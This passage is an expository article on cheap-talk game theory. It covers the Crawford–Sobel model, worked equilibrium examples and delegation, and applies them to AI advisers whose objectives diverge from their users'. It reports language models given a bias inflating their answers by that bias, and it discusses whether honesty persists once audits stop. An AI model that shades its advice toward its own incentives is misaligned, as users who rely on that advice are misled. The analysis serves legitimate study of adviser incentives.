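# How an adviser's bias limits what its advice reveals: cheap-talk models and AI advisers

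## Why a biased adviser is not believed

In game theory, cheap talk is a statement that has no direct consequences for the speaker, binds nobody and cannot be checked. A letting agent's claim about how many other people want the flat is cheap talk, and so is much of what a job applicant tells an employer. Cheap-talk models describe how much a listener can learn from such statements when the speaker knows more and wants a somewhat different outcome. The standard result comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), which showed that in equilibrium the speaker reveals only a range in which the truth lies, and that the listener learns more when the two parties' preferences are closer. The same question applies to AI systems, which often advise people on matters those people cannot observe themselves, and which may serve someone else's ends.

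Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, explain the idea with a job applicant, Sally, and a firm, Rayco. Sally knows whether her ability is high or low. Rayco thinks the two equally likely and must give her either a demanding job or an undemanding one. Sally is the adviser and Rayco is the principal (the literature calls them sender and receiver). Her ability is the state, the fact that the adviser knows and the principal does not.

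Suppose first that Sally would be bored in a job below her ability and miserable in one above it. She has no reason to lie, because a lie would put her in the wrong job. She states her ability, Rayco believes her, and the outcome is full revelation, meaning that the principal learns the state exactly. Now suppose that the demanding job pays better and Sally wants it whatever her ability. She will say "my ability is high" whether or not it is true, so Rayco learns nothing from the claim and still considers high and low ability equally likely. It gives her the undemanding job, because in Farrell and Rabin's numbers placing a low-ability worker correctly is worth three times as much to the firm as placing a high-ability one correctly. If Sally's ability is in fact high, she misses the job that suits her even though she told the truth, because Rayco had no reason to believe her.

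Both outcomes are equilibria. In an equilibrium, neither party gains by changing only its own strategy, and the principal's beliefs follow from how the adviser actually behaves. In a babbling equilibrium, messages carry no information and the principal ignores them. Such an equilibrium always exists, even where interests coincide. If Rayco ignores Sally, she loses nothing by talking at random, and if she talks at random, Rayco is right to ignore her. The definition of equilibrium allows this, though Farrell and Rabin reasonably regard it as absurd for two parties who share a language and have no conflict of interest.

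The definition also doesn't attach meanings to words. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Blume, Lai and Lim, 2017), a survey of experiments that shares its title with the 1982 paper, retells an example from the philosopher David Lewis. The sexton of Old North Church signals to Paul Revere by hanging no lantern if the British soldiers are staying put, one if they are coming by land and two if they are coming by sea. The lanterns have no meaning of their own, and the code works because the two men agreed on it and want exactly the same thing.

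Thomas Schelling pointed out in 1960 that talk works very differently between parties with common interests than between parties with opposed ones. When one side's gain is the other's loss, no equilibrium gives either party a better outcome than babbling would. According to Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course on game theory, the cases between these two extremes motivated Crawford and Sobel's work.

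Sally's story also has such a case if her ability is a number rather than just high or low, and if Rayco raises both her pay and its demands as its opinion of her rises. She wants Rayco to overestimate her ability somewhat, but not so much that it gives her a job she cannot do. If her true ability is t, she most wants Rayco to believe it is t + b. The number b is her bias, meaning how far the adviser's preferred decision is from the principal's, given the same facts.

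Rayco knows b but cannot correct for it by marking down Sally's claims. If Rayco subtracts some amount c from whatever she says, Sally claims t + b + c and gets what she wanted, and a larger discount only produces a larger claim. But as Farrell and Rabin explain, talk can convey something without being precise. If Rayco will form only one of a few widely spaced opinions of Sally, every exaggeration open to her may be too big to be worth making.

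### A worked example with four states

A numerical example from Wolitzky shows this. The state ω is 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4. The adviser sees it and sends a message, and the principal then chooses a number a. The principal's loss is (a − ω)², so it wants a to match the state. The adviser's loss is (a − ω − b)² with b = 3/16, so it wants a to be 3/16 above the state. Let the four states be equally likely. The principal then minimizes its expected loss by choosing the average of the states that are still possible given the message.

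If the principal believed every report and acted on it, the adviser would sometimes misreport the state. An adviser who sees 0 wants the principal to choose 3/16. If it reports 0, its loss is (3/16)². If it reports 1/4, the choice is 1/16 higher than it wants and its loss is (1/16)², which is nine times smaller. An adviser who sees 1/4 or 1/2 also gains by reporting one step higher. A principal who understands this cannot keep believing the reports, so full revelation cannot be sustained.

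A coarser report also fails. Suppose the adviser says only whether the state is in the lower half (0 or 1/4) or the upper half (1/2 or 3/4). The principal would choose 1/8 after the first message and 5/8 after the second. An adviser who sees 1/4 wants the principal to choose 7/16. The honest message would lead to a choice that is 5/16 too low, while the false one would lead to a choice that is only 3/16 too high, so the adviser sends the false one.

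An uneven split does work, with one message for 0 and another for any higher state. The principal chooses 0 after the first message and 1/2, the average of 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, after the second. An adviser who sees 0 still wants 3/16, but it can exaggerate only by sending the second message, which makes the choice 5/16 too high. Telling the truth makes the choice only 3/16 too low, so it tells the truth. Advisers who see a higher state want at least 7/16, so they prefer 1/2 to 0, and no adviser gains by sending the other message. There are eight ways to cut the four states into consecutive groups, and at this bias only this split and the babbling arrangement, which puts all four states in a single group, work.

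With these four states, full revelation is possible when the bias b is at most 1/8, because the nearest lie would overshoot the adviser's preferred action by at least as much as the truth falls short of it. When b is between 1/8 and 1/4, the lopsided split is the best available. Above 1/4, even an adviser who sees 0 prefers to claim a higher state, so only babbling is possible.

Whether the split into halves holds also depends on how likely each state is. Wolitzky notes that it can hold if 1/4 is much more likely than 0 and 3/4 much more likely than 1/2. The principal's two choices then move up towards 1/4 and 3/4, and the lower one is closer to what an adviser who sees 1/4 wants. Full revelation at a small bias is possible only because the gaps between the states stop the adviser from shading its report slightly. With a finer grid, the largest bias that allows full revelation shrinks to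 half the new gap. When the state can be any number between 0 and 1, any positive bias rules out full revelation.

### Measuring what the principal learns

The principal's expected squared error is the average of (a − ω)² when the principal makes the best use of the messages. It is the more practical of two measures of advice because it is the principal's average loss.

Normalised mutual information measures how much of the initial uncertainty the message removes. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, use it to score language models in the adviser's role. If H(ω) is the principal's uncertainty beforehand and H(ω | m) the uncertainty left on average after the message m, the measure is

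(H(ω) − H(ω | m)) / H(ω).

The measure runs from 0 for babbling to 1 for full revelation. H is entropy, which for equally likely states amounts to the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify the state. With four such states, it takes two questions. Learning which half contains the state answers one of them, so the measure is 0.5.

| What the principal can tell apart | Its choices | Expected squared error | Normalised mutual information | Equilibrium at b = 3/16? |
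|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (babbling) | 3/8 | 5/64 | 0 | Yes |
| 0 from anything higher | 0 or 1/2 | 2/64 | 0.41 | Yes |
| Lower half from upper half | 1/8 or 5/8 | 1/64 | 0.50 | No |
| Every state (full revelation) | The state itself | 0 | 1 | No |

Higher mutual information usually comes with a smaller error for the principal, but not always, because mutual information also counts information that doesn't help with the decision. Suppose a message only distinguishes the two outer states (0 and 3/4) from the two middle ones (1/4 and 1/2). It conveys one of the two bits needed to identify the state, so it scores 0.5. But the average of each pair is 3/8, so the principal makes the same choice either way and its error stays at 5/64, the same as under babbling.

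The adviser also loses when its advice reveals less. Wolitzky shows that with squared-error losses, the adviser's average loss is the principal's expected squared error plus b². At b = 3/16, that is 17/256 under the lopsided split and 9/256 under full revelation. Before seeing the state, the adviser would therefore gladly promise to report everything. But with cheap talk it cannot bind itself to that promise or prove that its later report is true, and once it has seen a 0 it would rather say 1/4.

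### Truthfulness and informativeness

The models require a distinction between truthfulness and informativeness, although in everyday speech an honest adviser and a useful one are much the same. A message is truthful if its literal content matches what the adviser knows. It is informative to the extent that it reduces the principal's uncertainty, whether or not it is true.

*Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel 2019), by one of the two economists behind the 1982 model, defines lying and telling the truth precisely. Suppose a message's accepted meaning is "the state is in this set". The message is a lie if the actual state is outside the set and true if it is inside. It is the whole truth only if the set contains the actual state and nothing else. Because these definitions don't depend on what the listener ends up believing, whether a message is true doesn't determine how informative it is.

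An adviser who always says "the state is somewhere from 0 to 3/4" never lies but tells the principal nothing. One who always reports the state plus 3/16 says something false every time, yet a principal who knows the habit can subtract 3/16 and recover the state exactly. Sobel gives the examples of sellers' inflated claims and overstated letters of recommendation, which mislead nobody if readers fully expect them. When Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave language models a bias and asked them for a message, the models typically replied with the state plus the bias.

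The harm from such an exaggeration depends on the principal. If the principal takes the number at face value, it makes exactly the choice the adviser wanted and has a squared error of b². At b = 3/16 this is 9/256, slightly worse than the 8/256 under the lopsided split. A principal that subtracts the bias makes no error, but then the exaggeration gains the adviser nothing, and an adviser pursuing its own payoff would start to exaggerate more. A constant exaggeration is therefore fully informative but not an equilibrium of the cheap-talk game, and an adviser that keeps to it is not pursuing its own interest with full foresight.

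The wording of an equilibrium message, by contrast, is arbitrary. Sobel proves that the adviser can phrase any equilibrium of the 1982 model in true but vague statements, and any informative one in lies. In the four-state example, it might say "above 0" for all three higher states, which is true, or "3/4" for all three, which is false in two of them. A principal who understands the usage chooses 1/2 in either case. The number of false statements is therefore a poor guide to how much a principal learns, and a rule against them would not change the outcome in this example.

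### The question for AI advisers

Hasani Balyani and colleagues give three examples of AI advisers whose objectives differ from the user's: recommender systems that companies tune for engagement, sales assistants tuned for purchases and negotiating agents tuned for concessions. Each system may have information that the user lacks. Can incentives alone secure truthful advice from such a system, or must its objectives nearly match the user's?

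An incentive here is anything added from outside that leaves the adviser's own wishes unchanged, such as a reward for good results, a penalty for falsehood, a rival adviser or the prospect of future dealings. In the four-state example, an adviser who sees 0 can cut its loss by 8/256 by reporting "1/4" to a principal who trusts it. A penalty just above 8/256 would deter this lie if it were sure to be imposed, and would also deter advisers who see 1/4 or 1/2 from lying. But someone has to learn the state afterwards to impose the penalty. If that happens one time in ten, the penalty must be ten times as large, and if it never happens, no penalty will work.

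The adviser and the decision-maker share preferences when the adviser's bias, b, is small. If b is below 1/8, the adviser reports all four states correctly even when nobody checks, because no available lie would bring the decision closer to the one it prefers.

An adviser might also want the principal to choose 3/16, see that reporting 1/4 would bring the choice nearer to that, and still report 0 because 0 is the truth. Farrell and Rabin remark that people seem to lie less than game theory suggests they should, although they then model a character, Sally, who tells the truth only when it benefits her. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, models reluctance to lie by reducing the adviser's payoff by an amount that grows with the size of the lie. His reasons for this reduction include penalties after an audit, the work of falsifying records, and the intrinsic aversion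 to lying that experimenters have found in people.

A fine for lying and a scruple against lying can look identical in the algebra, since each is subtracted from the adviser's payoff. Unlike the scruple, the fine stops working when the auditor leaves. But the scruple guarantees less than it may seem to, because an adviser can give a vague but true answer, such as "somewhere from 0 to 3/4", without violating it.

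An AI adviser that sees 0 and reports 0 may do so because it would be penalized for misreporting, because its bias is too small to make misreporting worthwhile, or because it is disposed to honesty. The report is the same in each case, so telling them apart requires changing the circumstances. If the report rises to 1/4 once the checks stop, the penalty was keeping it at 0. If it rises only when the adviser acquires a larger stake in a high number, the adviser reported 0 because its bias was small. If it stays at 0 through both changes, that is evidence of a disposition to honesty.

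## One adviser with a known bias: the Crawford–Sobel model

In the four-state example, an adviser with a small bias told the whole truth because it could not exaggerate slightly. In Crawford and Sobel's 1982 model, the state can be any number from 0 to 1, so the adviser can exaggerate by any amount. The adviser still sees the state ω and sends a free message, and the principal then chooses a number a. Neither can commit in advance, and each knows what the other wants.

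The general model allows payoffs other than squared errors. *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria* (Chen, Kartik and Sobel, 2008) restates its assumptions. In every state, each party has a single best decision, and its payoff falls at an increasing rate as the decision moves away from it. Raising the decision is worth more to both parties in higher states, so their best decisions rise with the state. The adviser's best decision is above the principal's in every state, and the smallest gap across states is ε > 0.

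Most applications use the uniform-quadratic case, in which all states between 0 and 1 are equally likely. As in the four-state example, the principal's loss is (a − ω)² and the adviser's is (a − ω − b)², so their preferred decisions always differ by b. *The Economics of Advice* (Ottaviani, 2000) uses this case to study financial advisers. The state is the amount an investor should put into a product. The adviser wants the investor to do well but also earns a commission that grows with the amount invested. If the amounts are shares of the investor's savings, a bias of 0.04 means the adviser wants her to invest four percentage points more than is best for her.

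### Why the adviser reveals only an interval

Full revelation fails for any positive bias b, because an adviser who sees state 0 could send the message for state b and get exactly the decision it wants.

The proof, as Wolitzky teaches it, shows why the adviser reveals an interval. It compares any two decisions that the adviser's messages bring about in equilibrium, a lower one, a, and a higher one, a′. This comparison rules out both a message that lumps very low states together with very high ones and an endless series of finer and finer hints.

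The adviser prefers the lower decision, a, in some states and the higher decision, a′, in others. Its preferences change smoothly with the state, so at some state t it likes the two decisions equally. With squared errors, t is the state at which the adviser's ideal decision, t + b, is halfway between a and a′. Below t the adviser always prefers a, and above t it always prefers a′, a property economists call single crossing. The states that lead to each decision therefore form an unbroken interval, and together the intervals cover everything from 0 to 1.

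The same comparison shows that the two decisions are at least 2b apart. The principal chooses a, the lower decision, only when the state is t or lower, so a cannot be above t. The midpoint of the two decisions is t + b, so a is at least b below the midpoint, and the full distance between the decisions is twice that. In the general model, the corresponding steps give a distance of at least ε.

Only a limited number of decisions that far apart fit between 0 and 1. At b = 0.04, the spacing alone allows at most 13, and the exact maximum in equilibrium is four. However many phrases the adviser uses, the principal will respond with at most four different decisions. This is called a partition equilibrium because the adviser reveals only which of several intervals contains the state.

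### The length of the intervals

When the principal learns that the state is in a certain interval, it chooses the midpoint, because all states are equally likely. At a boundary t between two intervals, the adviser must like the decisions for the two intervals equally well. Otherwise, an adviser who sees a state just to one side of t would send the message for the other interval.

The two decisions must therefore be equally far from t + b, which puts the upper decision 2b further from the boundary than the lower one. The distance from the boundary to each decision is half the length of that decision's interval. The upper interval is therefore 4b longer than the lower one. In symbols, with three successive boundaries t₁, t₂ and t₃, the adviser's indifference at t₂ means that

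t₂ + b − (t₁ + t₂)/2 = (t₂ + t₃)/2 − (t₂ + b),

which simplifies to

t₃ − t₂ = (t₂ − t₁) + 4b.

Advice from an adviser with an upward bias is therefore most precise at the bottom of the scale and vaguest at the top. The principal can take a low report more literally because the adviser has little reason to understate.

Suppose there are N intervals and the first has length ℓ. The lengths are then ℓ, ℓ + 4b, ℓ + 8b and so on, and they must add up to 1:

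Nℓ + 2bN(N − 1) = 1, so ℓ = (1 − 2bN(N − 1)) / N.

The first interval must have a positive length, so an equilibrium with N intervals exists exactly when 2bN(N − 1) is below 1. Solving for the largest whole number N gives

N = ⌈−1/2 + ½√(1 + 2/b)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. Hasani Balyani and colleagues use this number as the benchmark for their language models.

An equilibrium with two intervals requires 4b < 1, so when b is 1/4 or more, the only equilibrium is babbling, in which the adviser's message conveys no information. Yet the parties' interests still overlap considerably at b = 1/4, where full revelation would cut the adviser's expected loss from 0.146 to 0.063 and the principal's from 0.083 to zero.

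### A bias of 0.04

At b = 0.04, the expression 2bN(N − 1) is 0.96 for four intervals and 1.6 for five, so there can be at most four intervals. The first has length (1 − 0.96)/4 = 0.01, and each later one is 0.16 longer than the one before.

| State lies between | Length | Principal's decision | Expected squared error in this interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.00001 |
| 0.01 and 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.095 | 0.0024 |
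| 0.18 and 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.345 | 0.0091 |
| 0.51 and 1 | 0.49 | 0.755 | 0.0200 |

An adviser who sees 0.18 wants the decision to be 0.22. That is 0.125 away from both 0.095 and 0.345, so the adviser is indifferent between them, as it must be at a boundary. An adviser who sees 0.17 wants 0.21, which is closer to 0.095, so it sends the lower message. In the financial example, the adviser in effect tells the investor to put in next to nothing, a little, a fair amount or most of her savings, and she invests 0.5, 9.5, 34.5 or 75.5 per cent of them.

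Within an interval of length L, the expected squared error is L²/12, and the state falls in that interval with probability L. The principal's expected loss is therefore the sum of L³/12 over the four intervals, or about 0.0132. With no advice, the principal would choose 1/2 every time and have an expected loss of 1/12, or about 0.0833, so the advice removes about five-sixths of the loss. The parties want decisions only 0.04 apart, but this disagreement leaves the principal with a typical error (the square root of its expected loss) of about 0.115. About three-quarters of the remaining loss comes from the top interval.

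For any number of intervals, the principal's expected loss is

1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

The first term is what the principal would lose if the N intervals were equally long, and the second is the extra loss from their unequal lengths. At b = 0.04 the terms are 0.0052 and 0.0080, so the unequal lengths cause more of the loss than the small number of intervals does.

| Bias b | Most intervals possible | Boundaries | Principal's expected loss | Adviser's expected loss |
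|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.023, 0.086, 0.189, 0.331, 0.514, 0.737 | 0.0033 | 0.0034 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.01, 0.18, 0.51 | 0.0132 | 0.0148 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.013, 0.347 | 0.0263 | 0.0327 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.26 | 0.0352 | 0.0496 |
| 0.25 | 1 | none | 0.0833 | 0.1458 |

When the bias is small, the largest possible N² is close to 1/(2b), so each of the two terms in the principal's loss is about b/6 and the total is about b/3. Halving the bias therefore roughly halves the loss. Crawford and Sobel prove more generally, under some further assumptions, that the principal does better as the parties' preferences become more similar, provided they settle on the equilibrium with the most intervals. Still, the principal learns the state exactly only if b is zero.

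The adviser loses from this vagueness as well, because its expected loss is again the principal's plus b². To see why, write its loss as

(a − ω − b)² = (a − ω)² − 2b(a − ω) + b².

The middle term averages to zero because the principal responds to each message with the average of the states that lead to it. The decision is therefore no higher on average than it would be without the bias, and the adviser also bears the full loss from the principal's uncertainty. At b = 0.04, the adviser's expected loss is 0.0148, compared with 0.0016 if it could report truthfully and be believed.

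### Which equilibrium to expect

The formula for N gives the maximum number of intervals, and equilibria with fewer also exist. At b = 0.04 there are four equilibria, including babbling.

| Intervals | Boundaries | Principal's expected loss | Decision when the state is 0 | Distance from the 0.04 that the adviser wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.0833 | 0.5 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.0224 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
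| 3 | 0.173, 0.507 | 0.0135 | 0.087 | 0.047 |
| 4 | 0.01, 0.18, 0.51 | 0.0132 | 0.005 | 0.035 |

Crawford and Sobel's main theorem includes the claim that an equilibrium exists for every number of intervals up to the maximum. Their proof contained a mistake that went uncorrected for almost forty years. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) gives a counter-example to some of the proof's statements and a correct proof of the theorem, which is true as originally stated. According to Wolitzky, the error is in the step meant to show that if N intervals are possible, N − 1 are possible too. In the uniform-quadratic case, that step follows directly from the formula, because 2bN(N − 1) is smaller when N is smaller.

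Economists usually assume that the parties will settle on the equilibrium with the most intervals, because both prefer it before the adviser sees the state. Chen and colleagues don't find this convincing, because the adviser chooses its message after seeing the state, and by then it may prefer a different equilibrium. For example, an adviser who sees 0.46 wants the principal to choose 0.5. The principal chooses 0.5 under babbling, but 0.345 in the four-interval equilibrium.

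They also object to the common name for this equilibrium, "most informative", because adding an interval usually moves the existing boundaries too. At b = 0.04, the principal can tell a state of 0.1 from a state of 0.175 in the three-interval equilibrium but not in the four-interval one. The fourth interval also lowers the principal's loss only slightly, from 0.0135 to 0.0132.

Most general methods for discarding implausible equilibria restrict what the principal may believe after an unexpected message. They have no effect here because messages don't directly affect payoffs, so any equilibrium outcome can arise with the adviser using every available message some of the time, which leaves no message unexpected. Joseph Farrell proposed a stricter test in 1993. It assumes that the adviser always has an unused phrase available, and that the principal must believe a new claim about the state if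 the adviser would gain by making it whenever it is true, and only then. But when the uniform-quadratic case has more than one equilibrium, none of them passes this test.

Chen and colleagues propose a weaker condition, which they call "no incentive to separate". An adviser who sees the lowest state, 0, must like its equilibrium outcome at least as much as the outcome it would get if the principal knew the state was 0. A principal should be able to believe an upward-biased adviser who admits that the state is 0, so the adviser should never have to accept a worse outcome than it would get by admitting it.

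At b = 0.04, an adviser who proved that the state was 0 would get a decision of 0, which is 0.04 below what it wants. The last column of the table shows that an adviser in state 0 does worse than this in the first three equilibria and better in the fourth, so only the four-interval equilibrium passes. In the uniform-quadratic case, the equilibrium with the most intervals is the only one that passes, whatever the size of the bias. An equilibrium passes if its first interval is no longer than 4b. Substituting the formula for ℓ turns this into 2bN(N + 1) ≥ 1, which is also the condition under which one more interval would not fit.

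Chen and colleagues prove the same result for every version of the model in which moving the first boundary up moves all the later ones up. Without that property, the equilibria with the most intervals still pass the test, but others may pass as well. The test can also fail to single out one equilibrium when there are only a few states. In the four-state example with b = 3/16, an adviser who sees 0 is indifferent between the babbling decision of 3/8 and a decision of 0, so babbling passes.

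A slight reluctance to lie provides another argument for the condition. Suppose that messages are numbers with literal meanings, that the adviser slightly dislikes lying and dislikes larger lies more, and that a higher report never leads to a lower decision. Then the adviser cannot babble by sending the same report in every state, however weak its dislike of lying. If the common report were below 1, an adviser who sees 1 would do better to report 1, because it would avoid lying and the decision would be no lower. If the common report were 1, an adviser who sees 0 would do better to report 0, because it would avoid a large lie and the decision, somewhere between 0 and 0.5, would be at least as close to its preferred 0.04 as 0.5 is. Sobel's 2007 lecture notes outline this argument.

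Chen and colleagues show more generally that, as the cost of lying shrinks to zero, only equilibria that pass their test can remain. They get the same result by assuming a small chance that the adviser is simply honest and the principal simply credulous. Both results also assume that higher states lead to higher reports and higher reports to higher decisions. Wolitzky notes that it is unclear how much either the small chance of honesty or this ordering would achieve alone. Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022), in *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games*, keep the ordering but replace the chance of honesty with learning. Under a standard regularity condition, the two parties converge on a single equilibrium if each repeatedly adjusts to the other's current strategy.

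These arguments give good reason to expect something better than babbling when the bias is small. But a vanishingly small preference for honesty only helps the parties reach the best equilibrium of the original game, which still has just four intervals when b = 0.04.

### Handing over the decision

The adviser is vague because the principal will use whatever it learns to choose its own preferred decision. If the principal lets the adviser decide instead, the adviser chooses ω + b. The principal's error is then always b, and its loss is b². At b = 0.04 this is 0.0016, about an eighth of the 0.0132 it loses in the best cheap-talk equilibrium. The adviser's loss is zero, so both parties are better off than under cheap talk.

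Ottaviani shows that in the uniform-quadratic case, delegation beats talk whenever talk conveys anything at all. With two or more intervals, N² − 1 is at least 3, so the second term of the talk loss, b²(N² − 1)/3, is at least b², the loss from delegation. The first term is positive, so the total talk loss is larger. For small biases, the principal loses about b/3 with talk but only b² with delegation, so halving the bias roughly halves the talk loss and quarters the delegation loss.

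Delegation can be worthwhile even when b is 1/4 or more and the principal learns nothing from the adviser's advice. Without delegation, the principal would choose 1/2 every time and lose 1/12. Letting the adviser decide reduces that loss if b is below 1/(2√3), or about 0.289. The principal does better still by limiting the adviser's choices. Ottaviani cites Bengt Holmström's result that the best rule in this case is to let the adviser choose any number up to 1 − b. The principal's loss is then b² − (4/3)b³. At b = 0.04 the limit lowers the loss only from 0.0016 to 0.0015. It matters much more when the bias is large, and a limited adviser is better than no adviser for every bias below 1/2.

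Dessein (2002) made the comparison in a more general setting in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*. He found that a principal prefers to delegate to a better-informed agent unless the conflict between them is too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. He also found that keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off, unless the conflict is extreme.

Delegation helps only if the principal leaves the adviser's decision in place. Once the adviser has chosen 0.54, a principal who knows that b is 0.04 can work out that the state is 0.5 and would like to change the decision to 0.5. If the adviser expected this correction, its choice would be just another message, and the adviser would go back to being vague.

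For an AI system, delegation means letting the system act instead of advise. The calculation supports this only if the principal is right about the bias. If the principal thinks the bias is 0.04 but it is actually 0.4, the loss from full delegation is 0.16, almost twice the loss from having no adviser. A principal who keeps the decision and responds correctly to the advice never loses more than 0.0833 on average.

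Other arrangements can reverse Dessein's ranking. In *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy*, a minister hears a junior official's advice only through a senior official with the opposite bias. The senior official passes on a less precise version of the junior's report, which weakens the junior's reason to distort it. For some range of disagreement, the minister does better with this filtered advice than by delegating.

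*Informational control and organizational design* shows that restricting how precisely the adviser can observe the state can reverse the ranking. In the uniform-quadratic case, suppose that b is 0.04 and the adviser can learn only which of twelve equal intervals contains the state. The midpoints of neighbouring intervals are 0.083 apart. If the adviser reports the next interval up, the decision is 0.043 higher than it wants, but if it tells the truth, the decision is only 0.04 lower than it wants. It therefore tells the truth, and the principal's loss is 1/1728, or about 0.0006, which is just over a third of the loss under delegation. As in the four-state example, the gaps are wide enough that the adviser reports everything it knows, although here it knows less. This is difficult in practice because someone must be able to limit what the adviser observes without observing it first.

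### What the result depends on

The 4b rule, the loss formulas and the comparison with delegation at each bias all assume that states are equally likely and losses are squared errors. With other distributions or payoffs, the interval lengths change, but the adviser still reveals only which interval contains the state, as long as the model's general assumptions hold.

One of those assumptions is that the adviser wants a higher decision than the principal in every state. Without it, decisions would have no minimum distance between them, and the proof that there are finitely many would fail. The adviser must also want different decisions in different states, or its advice reveals nothing, as when Sally wanted the demanding job whatever her ability.

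The model also assumes that one adviser reports on one number, once. The adviser can send any message in any state and has no documents or tests to prove a claim. It cannot commit beforehand to a reporting rule, and nobody pays it for accuracy or punishes it for lying. Both parties know b exactly, so the principal can work out what each message means.

The principal must also be fully rational, and the adviser must be certain of this. Ottaviani shows that without this certainty, the adviser can end up revealing the state exactly to sophisticated principals. Suppose that some principals are naive and do whatever the adviser recommends, and that the adviser cannot tell them from the sophisticated ones. If the share of sophisticated principals is p, and recommendations can go above 1, there is an equilibrium in which the adviser always recommends ω + b/(1 − p). Sophisticated principals subtract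 b/(1 − p) to recover the state. The adviser has no reason to exaggerate further, because naive principals would then go too far beyond the action it prefers.

With equal numbers of sophisticated and naive principals and b = 0.04, the adviser exaggerates by 0.08. The sophisticated principals lose nothing, while the naive ones lose 0.0064 on average, four times what they would lose if all principals were naive. A constant exaggeration could not last against a principal known to be rational, but it is stable here because the naive principals believe it.

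## Several issues and several advisers

In the Crawford–Sobel model, an adviser with a large enough bias reveals nothing, but that model has only one adviser, who reports on a single number. An adviser who reports on two issues can compare them, and the comparison helps it on one issue and hurts it on the other. A principal with two advisers can use each one to limit what the other gains by lying.

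### A seller with two products

In *Persuasion by Cheap Talk*, Chakraborty and Harbaugh consider a seller who knows the quality of two goods and a buyer who will buy one of them or nothing. The seller wants a sale and doesn't care which good it sells. Each good's quality is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. So is the value the buyer places on buying nothing, which only she knows. Without advice, she expects either good to be worth 1/2, so she buys with probability 1/2.

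The buyer would learn nothing if the seller simply praised one good, just as with Sally's claim to high ability. Suppose instead that the seller says which of the two goods is better. The better good has an average quality of 2/3 and the other 1/3, so the buyer values the recommended good at 2/3 and buys it with probability 2/3. The buyer gains too, as her expected payoff rises from 0.625 to 0.722. Knowing both qualities exactly would raise it only to 0.75.

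The seller has no reason to lie, because recommending the worse good would also produce a sale with probability 2/3. Praising either good lowers the buyer's opinion of the other.

Comparisons can be credible even when the adviser cares more about one issue. In Chakraborty and Harbaugh's example, a news network wants its audience to think two scandals serious, and gains four times as much from raising the estimate for the first. If asked which scandal is worse, the network would always name the first, but a different comparison works. Each combination of the two scandals' seriousness is a point in a square, and the network reports which side of a line through the centre the truth is on. Turning the line through half a circle swaps the two sides, which reverses the network's preference between the two reports. At some angle in between, it must like both reports equally.

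If all combinations are equally likely, the network can truthfully report whether the second scandal's seriousness is above or below 0.32 plus 0.36 times the first's. The audience's estimates for the first and second scandals are 0.44 and 0.74 if the report is "above", and 0.56 and 0.26 if it is "below". Four times the first estimate plus the second is 2.5 in both cases. Playing up the first scandal raises the audience's estimate of it only slightly.

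The same argument works for any adviser whose payoff depends continuously on the principal's estimates and not on the state, provided the principal knows that payoff. When the payoff is a weighted sum of the estimates, as it is for the network, the adviser can keep dividing the possible states into smaller groups and reveal almost everything in all but one dimension. Chakraborty and Harbaugh also show that, in a Crawford–Sobel model with several issues, an adviser's preferences approach a weighted sum of this kind as its biases grow in a fixed ratio, and its gain from departing from such an equilibrium shrinks to zero.

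Credible comparisons don't always benefit everyone. If the seller auctions one product with two attributes, and bidders differ in which attribute they value, revealing which attribute is stronger raises the average price from 0.50 to 0.53 with four bidders but lowers it to 0.44 with two. In a jury trial, a defence lawyer can credibly say which of two aspects of the case is weaker. If conviction must be unanimous and two kinds of juror care about different aspects, saying so lowers the chance of conviction from 1/4 to 2/9 in a simple version of the model. Both kinds of juror are also worse off on average, because some convictions they wanted are lost when the other kind votes to acquit.

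### Small private tastes

These equilibria exist only if the adviser is exactly indifferent between its messages. Suppose the seller receives a tiny bonus for selling one of the two goods, and the buyer doesn't know which. The seller will then always recommend the good with the bonus, whichever is better, so the buyer learns nothing about quality from the recommendation and ignores it.

Wolitzky raises this doubt about all models in which the adviser's preferences don't depend on the state. Barton (2022), in *Robust Communication*, credits Diehl and Kuzmics (2021) with proving that the equilibria in Chakraborty and Harbaugh's model disappear under slight uncertainty about the adviser's preferences, and extends the result to settings with a finite number of actions. Chakraborty and Harbaugh had shown that communication can survive a small chance that the adviser has quite different preferences.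 In that case, the usual kind of adviser is still exactly indifferent between messages, whereas almost no adviser is indifferent when preferences vary continuously.

Communication can resume if the seller also cares slightly about whether the buyer gets the better good. If this concern outweighs the bonus except when the goods are almost equal, the seller will name the better good nearly every time.

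In Barton's own example, a salesperson earns twice as much commission for selling product B as for selling product A. One product is good and the other is bad, and each is equally likely to be the good one. The customer buys a product only if she is at least 75 per cent sure that it is good. In the simplest informative equilibrium, the salesperson always recommends B when B is good, and also recommends it one time in three when A is good. The customer always buys A if it is recommended. If B is recommended, the customer is exactly 75 per cent sure that it is good and buys it half the time, so both recommendations earn the salesperson the same commission on average.

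A salesperson who cares only about commission has the same incentives whether A or B is good. One with slight sympathy for the customer strictly prefers to recommend B when B is good. When A is good, a small change in how often the customer buys B keeps the average salesperson indifferent between recommending A and B, so each salesperson's small private tastes determine which one they recommend.

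Sympathy doesn't always help. Barton shows that it can prevent persuasion when an insurance broker sells policies with successively wider coverage, and that a slight aversion to lying preserves only a few simple patterns of communication. Still, if the adviser's tastes are even slightly private, a comparison is credible only if the adviser cares somewhat about the state, even if it cares far more about making a sale.

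### Advice that the principal cannot correct

In the Crawford–Sobel model, the adviser is vague because the principal would subtract the bias from any precise recommendation. Aybas and Callander (2024), in *Cheap Talk in Complex Environments*, study problems in which the principal cannot do this. A patient may know that her doctor's recommended treatment suits the doctor slightly better than it suits her, but not know which other treatment would suit her best.

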